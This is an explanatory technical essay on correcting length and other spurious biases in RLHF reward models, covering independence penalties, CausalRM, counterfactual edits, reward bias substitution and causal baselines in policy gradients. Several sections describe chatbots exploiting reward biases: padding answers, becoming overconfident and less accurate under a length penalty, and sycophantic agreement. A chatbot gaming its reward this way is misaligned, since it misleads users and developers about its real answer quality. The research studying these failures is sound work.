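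Selection can also mean that a score should be independent of length given the label, even when the text affects the label. Suppose a company drops every answer that was both short and rejected. All the remaining short answers were chosen, so even a score that ignores length will be higher for them on average. This difference disappears among the chosen answers alone. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) extends this reasoning to other causal graphs, where the independence that should hold depends on which variables one would adjust for.

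The two conditions, overall independence and independence given the label, usually conflict, and enforcing the wrong one can do harm. Veitch and colleagues trained classifiers to tell from a review whether a product was clothing, while ignoring the review's sentiment. A product's category affects what people write about it, so predictions should be independent of sentiment among reviews with the same label. Penalising overall dependence on sentiment instead made the predictions change more when positive and negative adjectives were swapped.

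People who rate chatbot answers read them before choosing, so independence should hold overall unless someone has selected the data. But these results assume that nothing else connects Z to the part of the text that Z doesn't affect. Veitch and colleagues call this assumption their main limitation, and warn that when it fails, the method discards more information than it needs to. The assumption is hard to defend for length, because better answers often contain more, which makes them longer.

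### When quality makes answers longer

Suppose an answer's quality, Q, and its padding, e, are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. Length is

L = Q + e.

Padding, e, means any length unrelated to quality, so it is negative for a terse answer. If readers care only about quality, the perfect reward is Q. Q is counterfactually invariant to length, since adding or cutting padding doesn't change it. But Q isn't independent of length, because better answers are longer, and the correlation between the two is 0.71.

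A developer who mistakes this correlation for a bias will subtract the part of the reward that length predicts. The covariance of Q and L is 1 and the variance of L is 2, so each unit of length predicts half a unit of reward:

Q − L/2 = Q − (Q + e)/2 = (Q − e)/2

The new reward is independent of length, but its correlation with quality has fallen from 1 to 0.71. Given two random answers, it picks the better one 75% of the time. Always picking the longer answer would do just as well, because length has the same correlation with quality.

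The subtraction also removes the invariance to length that the developer wanted. If two answers are equally good and one is a unit longer, the longer one now scores half a point less. A developer may want to penalise padding, since users have to read it, but should then choose the size of the penalty. Here the penalty is half a point only because of how much quality and padding happen to vary in the data.

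A better correction can't avoid this loss. Quality (Q) equals half of length (L) plus half of (Q − e), and those two parts are independent. A reward that is uncorrelated with length can reflect only the second part, so its correlation with quality can't exceed 0.71.

The result is the same if the original reward was biased. Suppose it was Q + L, which has a correlation of 0.89 with quality. Subtracting everything that length predicts still leaves (Q − e)/2. This is true for any reward of the form Q + bL. Whenever b is positive, the biased reward correlates better with quality than the corrected one does. The right correction would subtract only bL, but a developer can't work out b from scores and lengths alone. These correlations describe existing answers, though, and a chatbot trained on Q + L could keep raising its score by padding its answers. A developer may therefore still have good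 reason to correct the reward, although training can exploit a corrected reward too.

Enforcing independence given the label lowers the reward's correlation with quality by less. If the label were Q itself, the correlation wouldn't fall at all, because quality doesn't vary among answers with the same Q. But a preference label records only which of two answers was better. Even if raters always choose correctly, quality varies among the chosen answers, with a variance of 0.68, and higher quality still makes them longer. Removing the correlation between reward and length within the chosen and rejected groups means subtracting 0.41L instead of 0.5L. The resulting reward correlates 0.83 with quality.

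### A penalty for depending on length

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, train reward models to meet the independence condition. They sort answers into bins by length and add a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = preference loss + λ × sum of MMD over all pairs of bins

The preference loss is low when the model gives higher scores to the answers people chose. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much the score distributions of two bins differ, and is zero when they are the same. The penalty has weight λ. The unconditional version compares all answers, while the conditional version compares chosen answers only with chosen ones and rejected answers only with rejected ones.

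Wang and colleagues justify the penalty with a causal graph in which the part of an answer that length doesn't affect is statistically independent of length. The Q, L, e example breaks that assumption, so a large λ would push a perfect reward towards (Q − e)/2.

The length experiment used reward models based on Llama-3 8B, with 10, 20 or 30 bins and values of λ from 0.1 to 100, to train chatbots. The baseline was 56 chatbots trained with an ordinary reward model and various settings, including explicit length penalties. Chatbots trained with either version of the new penalty had higher win rates than the baseline.

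Wang and colleagues also had the reward models rank 50 answers to each prompt. As λ increased, the top-ranked answers became shorter, which the researchers interpret as reduced bias. But the top-ranked answers would also become shorter if the reward changed from Q to (Q − e)/2, so this test can't distinguish removing a bias from removing quality.

Their sycophancy experiment shows why the choice between the two versions matters. In 1,727 examples, a user suggested the correct answer to a question but expressed doubt. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen answer with 80% probability and to the rejected answer with 20% probability. They then trained chatbots and counted the test prompts on which all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase.

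| Reward model | Prompts with the phrase in every answer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% |
| Unconditional penalty | 62.6% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.8% |

This ordering fits the theory. The researchers used the label to decide where to put the phrase, so an accurate reward is independent of the phrase only given the label. About 80% of the answers with the phrase are chosen answers, compared with 20% of those without it. The unconditional penalty therefore penalises even a reward model that only recognises good answers. However, the user was right in every prompt, so the phrase was true, and the experiment tests removing a stock phrase more than removing flattery.

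The conditional version isn't always better. In a test on film reviews that mention acting, it moved a measure of bias from −20.9 to −7.7, where zero is ideal, while the unconditional version moved it to −13.2. But the conditional version also lowered accuracy from 72% to 61%, while the unconditional version raised it to 86%. The unconditional version also did best on a test of demographic discrimination, lowering the average score from 0.121 with an ordinary reward model to 0.058. Independence is easier to defend in that test, because an answer's quality should seldom depend on the race or gender mentioned in it.

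The penalty can also leave a length bias because it pools answers to different prompts. Suppose an answer's length is P + W, where P is the usual length for its prompt and W is the difference from that length. If P and W are independent and normal with equal variances, the score W − P is independent of length overall. Yet among answers to the same prompt, the score rises by one point for each extra unit of length. Subtracting P doesn't affect the preference loss, which only compares answers to the same prompt. Veitch and colleagues warn that a score can be independent of a feature without being invariant to it when an omitted variable affects both the feature and the text, as the prompt does here. Applying the penalty to the differences in score and length between two answers to the same prompt would avoid this problem.

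### Splitting an answer into causal and non-causal factors

The independence penalty requires developers to name each spurious feature in advance. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a method meant to avoid this requirement. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a chatbot against a reward model.

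CausalRM converts a language model's embedding of the prompt and answer into two shorter lists, a "causal" list of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" list of 512. Its training loss has four main aims:

1. The score, which uses only the causal list, should predict people's choices.
2. The causal list should contain as little other information as possible.
3. The two lists together should be enough to reconstruct the original embedding.
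4. A second predictor, which uses only the non-causal list, should be unable to predict people's choices.

The fourth aim uses gradient reversal. Training improves the second predictor, but changes the non-causal list to make that predictor worse. This should remove information about preferences from the list.

Yang and colleagues tested CausalRM on mathematics, using pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, and on dialogue, using human preferences from hh-rlhf. CausalRM picked the preferred answer 70.1% of the time in mathematics and 72.3% in dialogue, compared with 68.3% and 71.1% for the best competing methods. On datasets unlike the training data, it scored 85.6% in mathematics and 62.3% in dialogue, compared with 83.0% and 60.7%. A model trained with CausalRM as its reward model solved 74.0% of the mathematics problems, compared with 72.5% for one trained with the best alternative and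 67.8% for one trained with an ordinary reward model.

However, CausalRM sorts information by whether it predicts people's choices, and none of its four aims identifies causes. If raters choose long answers because they are long, length helps predict their choices, so the first aim puts length in the causal list and the fourth removes it from the non-causal one. In the Q, L, e example, CausalRM could learn the perfect reward Q if raters judged only quality, and the four aims would not require it to remove the link between quality and length. If raters judged by Q + L, it would learn Q + L.

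CausalRM handled an inserted phrase better than this argument would suggest. Yang and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. If they selected these answers independently, the chosen answer was the one with the phrase in 94% of the pairs where only one answer had it. The phrase should therefore count as causal by CausalRM's criterion. Yet on test data where 30% of answers had the phrase, CausalRM's accuracy was only 1.7 points lower than without any inserted phrases, while an ordinary reward model's was 11.4 points lower. The limit on information in the causal list may have helped, but the division into causal and non-causal factors doesn't explain the result.

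Yang and colleagues grouped correct mathematics solutions by length and compared the average scores. CausalRM's averages had a standard deviation of only 0.03 across the groups, while the other reward models gave long solutions clearly lower scores. Equal averages are the right result if only correctness matters and the model can recognise it. But if long solutions are wrong more often, it is reasonable for a model that can't tell whether a solution is right to score long ones lower, and the test would count this as length bias. The test also reveals little about dialogue, where the usual concern is that raters like length too much.

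### Training pairs that vary content and length separately

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) use a language model to create some of the missing counterfactual answers, an approach called counterfactual data augmentation. They started with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer and had GPT-4o-mini edit the answers in two ways.

Content-fixed edits change an answer's length but keep its meaning, for example by adding filler, deleting repetition or simplifying phrases. Length-fixed edits change the content, for example by removing details or substituting information, but keep the answer in the same length band (out of five). A classifier checked whether the edits preserved the meaning, and this filter removed fewer than 1% of them.

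The researchers use the content-fixed edits to find length bias in a reference reward model. Suppose the model scores a long answer A higher than a short answer B. The researchers replace A with A′, which has A's content and B's length. If the model now scores B higher, the comparison has flipped. They call a pair length-biased if more than half of its edited comparisons flip, and 47% of the pairs met this criterion.

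The reasoning works if the score is the sum of a content part and a length part. At equal length, the length parts cancel, so the comparison shows which content the model scores higher. But if shortening A also removed something useful, B might score higher for that reason, and the 47% could be too high.

The new training data contain 412,286 pairs. About half are flipped comparisons, such as B preferred to A′. The rest pair an original answer with a worse version of about the same length, and the original is always preferred.

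This method assumes only that an editor can change quality or length without changing the other, and that length has no value of its own once the content is fixed. Quality and length don't have to be independent. In the Q, L, e example, edits that keep the content fixed change e but not Q, so they can in principle separate padding from length that comes with quality.

The training pairs only partly use this advantage. Suppose a reward model's score is uQ + vL, where u and v are weights that training can change. For two answers of equal length, the difference in score is u times the difference in quality, and v drops out. These pairs can teach the model to value quality, but not to stop valuing length. To push v towards zero, training would need pairs with the same content and different lengths, labeled as ties, but Kim and colleagues leave ties out of the training data.

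Their results are consistent with this gap. They measured accuracy on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred the answer that was shorter by at least two length bands.

| Reward model | Accuracy when the shorter answer is preferred |
|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 24.9% |
| Same model after light fine-tuning on the new pairs | 24.8% |
| Same model after full fine-tuning on the new pairs | 49.3% |
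| Base language model trained on the new pairs | 50.8% |

Light fine-tuning, which adjusts relatively few parameters, left the preference for length unchanged. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the limits of partial fine-tuning. Alternatively, the new pairs may do little to discourage this preference, and full fine-tuning may have removed it mainly by overwriting what the model had learned before.

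Random guessing would also achieve an accuracy of about 50%. On the first version of RewardBench, a general test in which a model picks the better of two answers, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 50.6% and the original 48.6%. These scores show that the preference for length weakened, but they are little evidence that the reward models learned to recognise good content.

The chatbots trained against these reward models provide stronger evidence. They competed with Llama 2 7B Chat on AlpacaEval's questions.

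| Reward model used in training | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 25.7% | 17.0% | 2,061 |
| Existing reward model | 28.5% | 19.0% | 2,048 |
| ODIN | 11.3% | 12.2% | 1,026 |
| Existing model, fully fine-tuned on the new pairs | 32.6% | 37.2% | 1,118 |

The raw win rate matters most here because it doesn't adjust for length. With the new pairs, it rose by 4 points while the answers became about half as long. Shorter answers alone can't explain the gain, since ODIN, an earlier method that trains separate outputs for quality and length and then discards the length output, produced even shorter answers that lost far more often. So the new reward model must have rewarded something useful besides brevity, at least by the AI judge's standard.

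The edits may also introduce a spurious feature. In every pair with a deliberately worsened answer, GPT-4o-mini edited only the rejected answer, so a reward model could learn to recognise traces of editing instead of worse content. RATE avoids a similar problem by comparing two rewrites with each other. Having GPT-4o-mini rewrite the preferred answer as well could work the same way here.

### Replacing the activity of neurons

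Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, correct a finished reward model without retraining it. They find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with length or one of four other features, such as bold text, and replace that activity with its median. They treat these neurons as mediators and the remaining difference between two answers' scores as a controlled direct effect. Setting the neurons' activity directly avoids the collider bias that comes from comparing answers that happen to be equally long. But in the Q, L, e example, a neuron that represents quality perfectly would have a correlation of 0.71 with length, so the method might replace its activity too. The share of pairs in which the longer answer was preferred fell from 54.9% to 51.7% for one reward model, but went from 63.2% to 63.4% for the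 other, in which the method changed far fewer neurons.

### What the benchmarks can detect

Tests that use only pairs in which the shorter answer is better, like the Chatbot Arena test above, can't detect the loss of useful length. In the Q, L, e example, the damaged reward (Q − e)/2 gets every such pair right, because an answer that is both better and shorter must also have less padding, so Q and −e are both higher for it. On the other three quarters of pairs, where the better answer is longer, the damaged reward is right only 67% of the time, while the perfect reward Q is always right.

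Results from Shinoda and colleagues show both sides of this trade-off. RM-Bench, a test for reward models, has an Easy part in which the better answer has the more elaborate style and a Hard part in which it has the plainer one. One correction they tried uses regression to estimate the average score at each length and subtracts it, which is the same operation that turned Q into (Q − e)/2.

| Version of the FsfairX reward model | Easy | Hard | Overall |
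|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Regression on length | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Neuron replacement | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The regression greatly improved accuracy on the Hard part but lost almost as much on the Easy part, and overall accuracy didn't change. The fixed penalty per character, the crudest of the three corrections, had the best overall result. Neuron replacement kept the model's accuracy on elaborate answers but hardly changed this reward model.

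An overall average also depends on how often the benchmark's better answer is the longer one, so it may not apply to a product where that proportion differs. Length-controlled win rates are no better for this purpose, because they also remove the benefit of extra content.

Of the three training methods, only the edited pairs can train a reward model to distinguish padding from useful length. The independence penalty treats both the same, so it suits features unrelated to quality. CausalRM can preserve the reward for useful length, but it can't remove the reward for padding that raters like. Even the edited pairs leave out the most relevant comparison, in which one answer is longer because it contains more information.

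A better test would add padding to an answer and record the change in score, then do the same with relevant new content. In the Q, L, e example, new content raises the score under Q, Q + L and (Q − e)/2. Padding distinguishes the three because it leaves Q unchanged, raises Q + L and lowers (Q − e)/2. Kim and colleagues' content-fixed edits could supply the padded copies.

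## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Correcting a reward for length stops a chatbot from scoring higher by writing more, but the reward may still favour other features that have little to do with quality, and a chatbot trained on it can learn to exploit those instead. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) call this failure reward bias substitution. In their main experiment, a length penalty shortened a model's answers, as intended, but the model also became less accurate and more confident.

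### The experiment

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open chatbot, with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes four answers to each prompt, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. A KL penalty, which is a charge for moving away from the original model's behaviour, limits how far training can go. The reward was the score from an open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, minus a charge for length:

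reward = Skywork score − λ × (number of tokens)/100

The researchers set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four models with different random seeds at each value. With λ at 8, the penalty for an extra 25 tokens was 2 points. Because the researchers chose λ themselves, comparing the three groups gives the total effect of the penalty. The runs with λ at 0 show what reinforcement learning does without it.

They then tested the models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, the model writes its own answer and states the probability that that answer is right. The table gives 95% intervals for the two most important measures.

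| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |

Stated confidence exceeded TriviaQA accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points with λ at 8. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 added points, and higher confidence for the other 4. Confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. In a random pair of one correct and one wrong answer, the correct one had the higher confidence 72% of the time without the penalty and 65% with λ at 8.

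The results at λ = 4 show an effect in the same direction, but it could be due to chance. The interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 is wide, so accuracy probably varied a lot across the four runs.

### Why another feature can take over

Features such as length and confidence each give some information about quality and are correlated with one another, and reward models learn to use all of them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five high-quality reward models still had biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence. Studies it cites found that reward models score an answer higher when it states higher confidence, even if the rest of the answer is identical.

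Without a length penalty, a hedge such as "I'm not certain, but it may be" can lose points for sounding unsure but regain some by making the answer longer. With λ at 8, ten tokens of hedging lower the score by a further 0.8 points, so the chatbot gains more by leaving them out.

Length is also related to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts by people who other users thought had behaved badly. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post. This is only an association, but it suggests that a length penalty could encourage agreement. The training experiment showed no clear sign of that. When a user questioned a correct answer, the model abandoned it 58% of the time without the penalty and 60% with λ at 8.

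The evidence that hedging explains the main result is indirect. The Skywork model scored answers to general prompts, where confidence is a matter of tone, while the researchers measured confidence as a number attached to a trivia answer. They didn't test whether confident answers earned more reward after training. They also didn't count refusals. They consider refusals an unlikely explanation for the lost accuracy, but they cite an earlier experiment in which a model trained with the same kind of penalty refused too often. Another set of runs could combine the length penalty with a reward that doesn't depend on confidence. If TriviaQA accuracy still fell, rewarding confidence would not be the main cause.

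### Subtracting a feature's linear contribution

In this experiment the researchers chose the strength of the penalty by hand. Many published corrections estimate it from audit data, a fixed set of answers on which developers measure a reward's biases. Lamparth and colleagues describe the standard method as a projection. The developer measures several features of each audit answer, such as length, confidence and sycophancy, and regresses the reward on all of them. If g is the coefficient on length, then

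corrected reward = reward − g × length.

Running the regression again on the same data now gives length a coefficient of exactly zero and leaves the other coefficients unchanged.

Lamparth and colleagues point out that this removes an association in the audit data, which may differ from length's causal contribution. The coefficient g measures how the reward varies with length among audit answers that are alike in the other measured features. Interpreting g as the controlled direct effect of length requires assumptions about unmeasured features that preference data can't support. For example, if nobody measured how informative the answers were, subtracting g × length would cause the kind of quality loss calculated in the previous section.

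The coefficient also depends on which answers the audit data contain. In one of the paper's simulations, where reward varies nonlinearly with length, changing only the average length of the audit answers moved g from 1.0 to −1.4. Correcting with the first value lowered true quality after training, while correcting with the second raised it.

### What audit data can't show

A developer who corrects a reward wants to know how a chatbot trained on the corrected reward will behave. Lamparth and colleagues classify the possible results by comparing that chatbot with one trained on the uncorrected reward.

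| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

These labels describe what changed but don't explain why. At λ = 8, confidence rose and TriviaQA accuracy fell, so the experiment counts as harmful substitution even if the penalty reduced accuracy for reasons unrelated to confidence.

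Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from the audit data alone can distinguish successful correction, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. The result covers accuracy at picking the better answer, correlation with length, and any combination of such scores. It holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every audit answer.

A simplified version of their proof shows why. Suppose length, confidence and quality are normally distributed, each with variance 1, and uncorrelated in the audit data. The reward is the sum of all three, so the projection subtracts length and leaves confidence plus quality. A developer might use this corrected reward to train any of three chatbots. Before training, confidence and quality are uncorrelated in each chatbot's answers, but the way length relates to them differs between chatbots.

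With a KL penalty of weight 1, training raises each feature's average by that feature's coefficient in the reward, plus every other feature's coefficient times the correlation between the two. Suppose a chatbot's long answers tend to be better but more hedged, so length has a correlation of 0.5 with quality and −0.5 with confidence. The uncorrected reward then raises quality by 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and confidence by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The corrected reward has no length term and raises each by 1.

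| Long answers before training | Rise in confidence: uncorrected, corrected | Rise in quality: uncorrected, corrected | Result of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1 | Success |
| Better but more hedged | 0.5, 1 | 1.5, 1 | Harmful substitution |
| Better | 1, 1 | 1.5, 1 | Overcorrection |

The audit gives the same results in all three cases because the audit answers, their true quality and both versions of the reward are the same. The cases differ only in how features correlate in the answers each chatbot writes, and the audit data contain no information about that. In the middle row, the reward for confidence doesn't change. The reward for length had kept confidence down by encouraging hedged answers, and the correction removed that effect.

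The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. It also assumes that the audit answers come from a source other than the chatbot about to be trained. If they come from that chatbot, a developer who knows the weight of the KL penalty can reweight them to predict the result of training. The prediction becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the chatbot rarely wrote before training.

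Audit scores can still be useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models that compared accuracy on RewardBench with the quality of the resulting answers. The rank correlation was 0.75 when the reward model picked the best of several answers, and 0.61 after reinforcement learning. These correlations are imperfect, so a chatbot trained with a reward model that has a good audit score could be poor.

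### Measuring the newly trained model

The remedy is to train one chatbot on the uncorrected reward and another on the corrected one, then measure true quality and several spurious features in their answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these measurements are enough to classify the result. The proof is short because the same quantities define the categories.

They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the comparison with a second starting model from a different family. They also want developers to report the spread of rewards before and after a correction. Halving every reward leaves all rankings unchanged but affects training the same way as doubling the KL penalty, so a correction can change a chatbot just by shrinking the rewards.

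If quality falls, the developer can repeat the training with weaker versions of the correction. The full correction was too strong if any weaker version does better than no correction, but if they all do worse, the correction is removing something useful.

A good result applies only to the features that someone measured. Lamparth and colleagues cite another group's audit of the same Skywork model. That group tested 17 attributes and found 10 that the reward model favoured and an AI judge disliked. Few developers would think to track some of these, such as triple spaces between words or an invented quotation from a named official.

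### Published corrections tested on selected answers

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published length corrections on five reward models. The first, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), subtracts a smooth curve that estimates the average reward at each length. The second, from Fein and colleagues, finds a direction in the reward model's internal activity that separates long answers from short ones, and removes it.

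For each prompt, a small Llama model wrote 64 answers and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. On AlpacaEval prompts, the curve reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all answers were pooled. But the reward model only chooses between answers to the same prompt, and among those the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The curve was fitted to pooled answers, so it has the same weakness as the pooled independence penalty in the previous section.

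The win rates below compare each corrected reward model's choices with those of the uncorrected model, using AlpacaEval's length-controlled method. A rate of 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Same-prompt correlation, uncorrected | With curve subtracted | With direction removed | Win rate, curve | Win rate, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
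| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Subtracting the curve lowered the win rate for two reward models and raised it for two. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it reduced the accuracy of the Allen Institute model's choices from 71.5% to 67.9%. Removing the direction did better overall, but it lowered the Allen Institute model's win rate more than subtracting the curve did.

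These results show that a correction can pass an audit and still make selection worse. The researchers measured no features besides length, so the losses could as easily come from overcorrection as from substitution. Most of the changes in win rate are small, and a length-controlled win rate can shift when the selected answers change in length. The comparison between the two methods also needs some caution, because Lamparth and Fein helped develop the one that did better and left the other at its default strength, although Huang and colleagues let users adjust that strength.

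Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting preference-based training. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the re-tests above. Another twelve reported that the trained or selected policy gave better answers, but didn't report how other spurious features changed, which is needed to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the quality of the policy's answers, and none of the 30 measured their confidence. The survey therefore found no correction with enough evidence to count as a clear success, but missing evidence doesn't mean that a correction failed.

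### How far the result extends

The training experiment used one 3-billion-parameter model, one reward model and one set of prompts, and it cut answers off at 256 tokens during training. It also used a direct penalty fixed at 8 points per 100 tokens. That may have been far stronger than needed to correct the bias, because the Skywork model's uncorrected scores had a correlation of only 0.134 with length among answers to the same prompt. A projection would set the strength of the correction from data. The experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot trained with a projection would also become overconfident.

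Length penalties don't always have serious side effects. *side effects of length penalty in rl*, a forum post about work by Luc Feron and a colleague, describes two other small models trained on mathematics with a penalty on the length of their written reasoning. The models took more shortcuts, but the researchers found none of the side effects too concerning. The models' reasoning became more faithful in a test where the question included a hint. Mathematics answers can be checked, so a model rewarded for correctness would gain little by sounding confident.

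The classification also depends on how true quality is measured. Lamparth and colleagues used TriviaQA accuracy, which fell. If they had used MMLU accuracy, the result would be a case of neutral substitution, because confidence rose and accuracy hardly changed. Neither test measures how good the answers were on the general prompts used in training.

The remedy needs a measure of quality, which an answer key can provide for trivia and mathematics. But developers rely on reward models mostly for tasks without an answer key, where they would have to use human raters or an AI judge. If the judge also gives confident answers higher scores, it could rate a harmful substitution as an improvement.

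## Reinforcement learning signals adjusted for later events

Developers add a length penalty to change what a model learns. They also routinely subtract a quantity called a baseline from the reward, but the aim is to reduce noise without changing what the model learns. This works if the baseline depends only on the situation before the model acts. If it depends on something the action has affected, such as the length of the finished answer, training can favour the worse action.

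In reinforcement learning, the cause is the action the model chose, which can be a move in a game, a single token or a whole answer. The outcome is the reward, and the goal is to estimate the action's total effect on it.

### Baselines and the policy gradient

In a given situation, a model picks each possible action a with some probability π(a). Policy gradient methods let the model act, record the reward R, and move the model's parameters in the direction

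R × ∇ log π(a),

where ∇ log π(a) is the direction that most quickly raises the log-probability of the chosen action. Averaged over many actions, this update raises the expected reward, but individual updates are noisy. If all rewards lie between 90 and 110, every action the model tries gets a push upwards, and good actions gain on bad ones only because their pushes are slightly stronger. Subtracting a baseline b of 100 gives

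(R − b) × ∇ log π(a),

so an action with a reward of 95 now gets a push downwards. Researchers call R − b the advantage.

If b depends only on the situation, the subtracted term averages zero. Since π(a) × ∇ log π(a) = ∇π(a), its average is

Σ π(a) × b × ∇ log π(a) = b × Σ ∇π(a) = b × ∇1 = 0.

The last steps hold because the probabilities always sum to 1, whatever the parameters are.

Taking b outside the sum requires it to be the same for every action, as *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) points out. Suppose the baseline is instead b(M), a function of a later feature M. The subtracted term then averages

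Σ ∇π(a) × E[b(M) | a].

This is zero if the baseline has the same average after every action. A particular baseline could meet that condition by chance, but it holds for every function b only if M is independent of the action, given the situation. If the average differs between actions, the model learns to maximise R − b(M) instead of R.

### A signal that vanishes and one that reverses

If M reveals the reward, for example because it includes the final score of a game, the most accurate baseline equals the reward. The advantage is then zero after every action, and the model learns nothing.

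The signal can also reverse, as in the opening section's worked example, where M = 2T + U + e and Y = 3T + 3U + e. Suppose T = 1 and T = 0 are two ways of answering that the model picks with equal probability, and the rating Y is the reward. T = 1 earns 3 points more on average.

A developer now uses a straight line that predicts the reward from length as the baseline. T has a variance of ¼, while U and e each have a variance of 1, so

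Var(M) = 4 × ¼ + 1 + 1 = 3

Cov(M, Y) = 6 × ¼ + 3 + 1 = 5.5.

The slope of the best-fitting line is 5.5/3, or 1.83. Choosing T = 1 adds 2 units of length, which raises the baseline by 2 × 1.83 = 3.67. The advantage of T = 1 over T = 0 is 3 − 3.67 = −0.67, so training makes T = 1 less likely even though it is the better way of answering.

The earlier regression gave −1 because it included both T and M, which made the slope on M exactly 2. Any slope above 1.5 reverses the sign. Subtracting this baseline has the unintended effect of a length penalty of 1.83 points per unit.

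### Later information that carries nothing about the action

Later events can still help separate skill from luck. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber et al., 2020) gives the example of Alice, who plays football with strangers and makes mistakes but wins because her teammate Megan is strong. If the baseline is an even chance of winning, the victory makes Alice more likely to repeat her mistakes. Alice learns how good Megan is only during the game, but the baseline can include Megan's skill because Alice's play doesn't affect it. The win is then roughly as expected, so Alice learns little from it. Including the number of goals Megan scored would be riskier, because that may depend on Alice's passes.

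Mesnard and colleagues train a network to find such information by itself. It reads the whole episode, including what happened after the action, and condenses it into a summary, Φ. Training gives the summary two aims:

1. A second network should be able to predict the reward from the situation and Φ. Its prediction is the baseline.
2. A third network, which tries to predict the action from the situation and Φ, should do no better than the probabilities π(a) that were known beforehand.

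The second aim is to remove information about the action from Φ, much as CausalRM tried to remove information about people's choices from its non-causal list. Mesnard and colleagues prove that if Φ is independent of the action given the situation, the update is unbiased and the advantage has no more variance than with an ordinary baseline.

In the worked example, length (M) fails this test, but M − 2T passes. M − 2T is how much longer or shorter an answer is than usual for that way of answering. Calculating it requires T, but the result, U + e, is independent of T. The best prediction of the reward from U + e has a slope of 2. The table omits constants, which don't affect the comparison.

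| Baseline | Advantage of T = 1 over T = 0 | Variance of the signal for each action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 10 |
| Question's richness, 3U | 3 | 1 |
| Length, 1.83M | −0.67 | 2.06 |
| Adjusted length, 2(M − 2T) | 3 | 2 |

The two baselines that use length remove nearly the same amount of noise, so a developer who checked only the noise would miss that one of them reverses the signal.

Another fix leaves the information about the action in the baseline and corrects for it by multiplying the baseline by π(a)/P(a | Φ). Suppose a model picks each of two actions half the time, but later events imply an 80% chance that it picked the first. The correction multiplies the baseline by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 after the first action and by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 after the second. Multiplying these factors by the actions' 80% and 20% chances gives 0.5 for each, so the subtracted term cancels again. *Hindsight Credit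 Assignment* (2019) applies this correction with the reward as the later feature. The correction fails if Φ rules out an action, and large ratios add noise.

Mesnard and colleagues tested their method on a simple task. The agent saw a whole number C between −10 and 10 and chose a number A from the same range. Its reward was −(C − A)² plus random noise, so the best choice was always A = C. Afterwards it received feedback that mixed C, A and the noise. A baseline with unrestricted use of this feedback could predict the whole reward, including the part due to the agent's choice, and the advantage would then be zero.

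As the noise increased, the ordinary policy gradient did much worse, while the new method was largely unaffected. With very little noise, the new method lost some performance because Φ still contained some information about the action, so the baseline subtracted part of the reward the agent had earned. Weakening the penalty that enforces independence sharply reduced performance. This comparison is the most relevant here because it changes how well the independence condition holds while keeping the task and the feedback the same.

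In a harder task, the agent had to pick up a key, collect ten apples in a second room and open a door in a third. The door was worth 1 point, while each apple was worth 1 or 10 points at random, which made the value of the key hard to detect. A standard method needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80% of the time, and the new method reached that rate much sooner. When every apple was worth 1 point, both methods solved the task.

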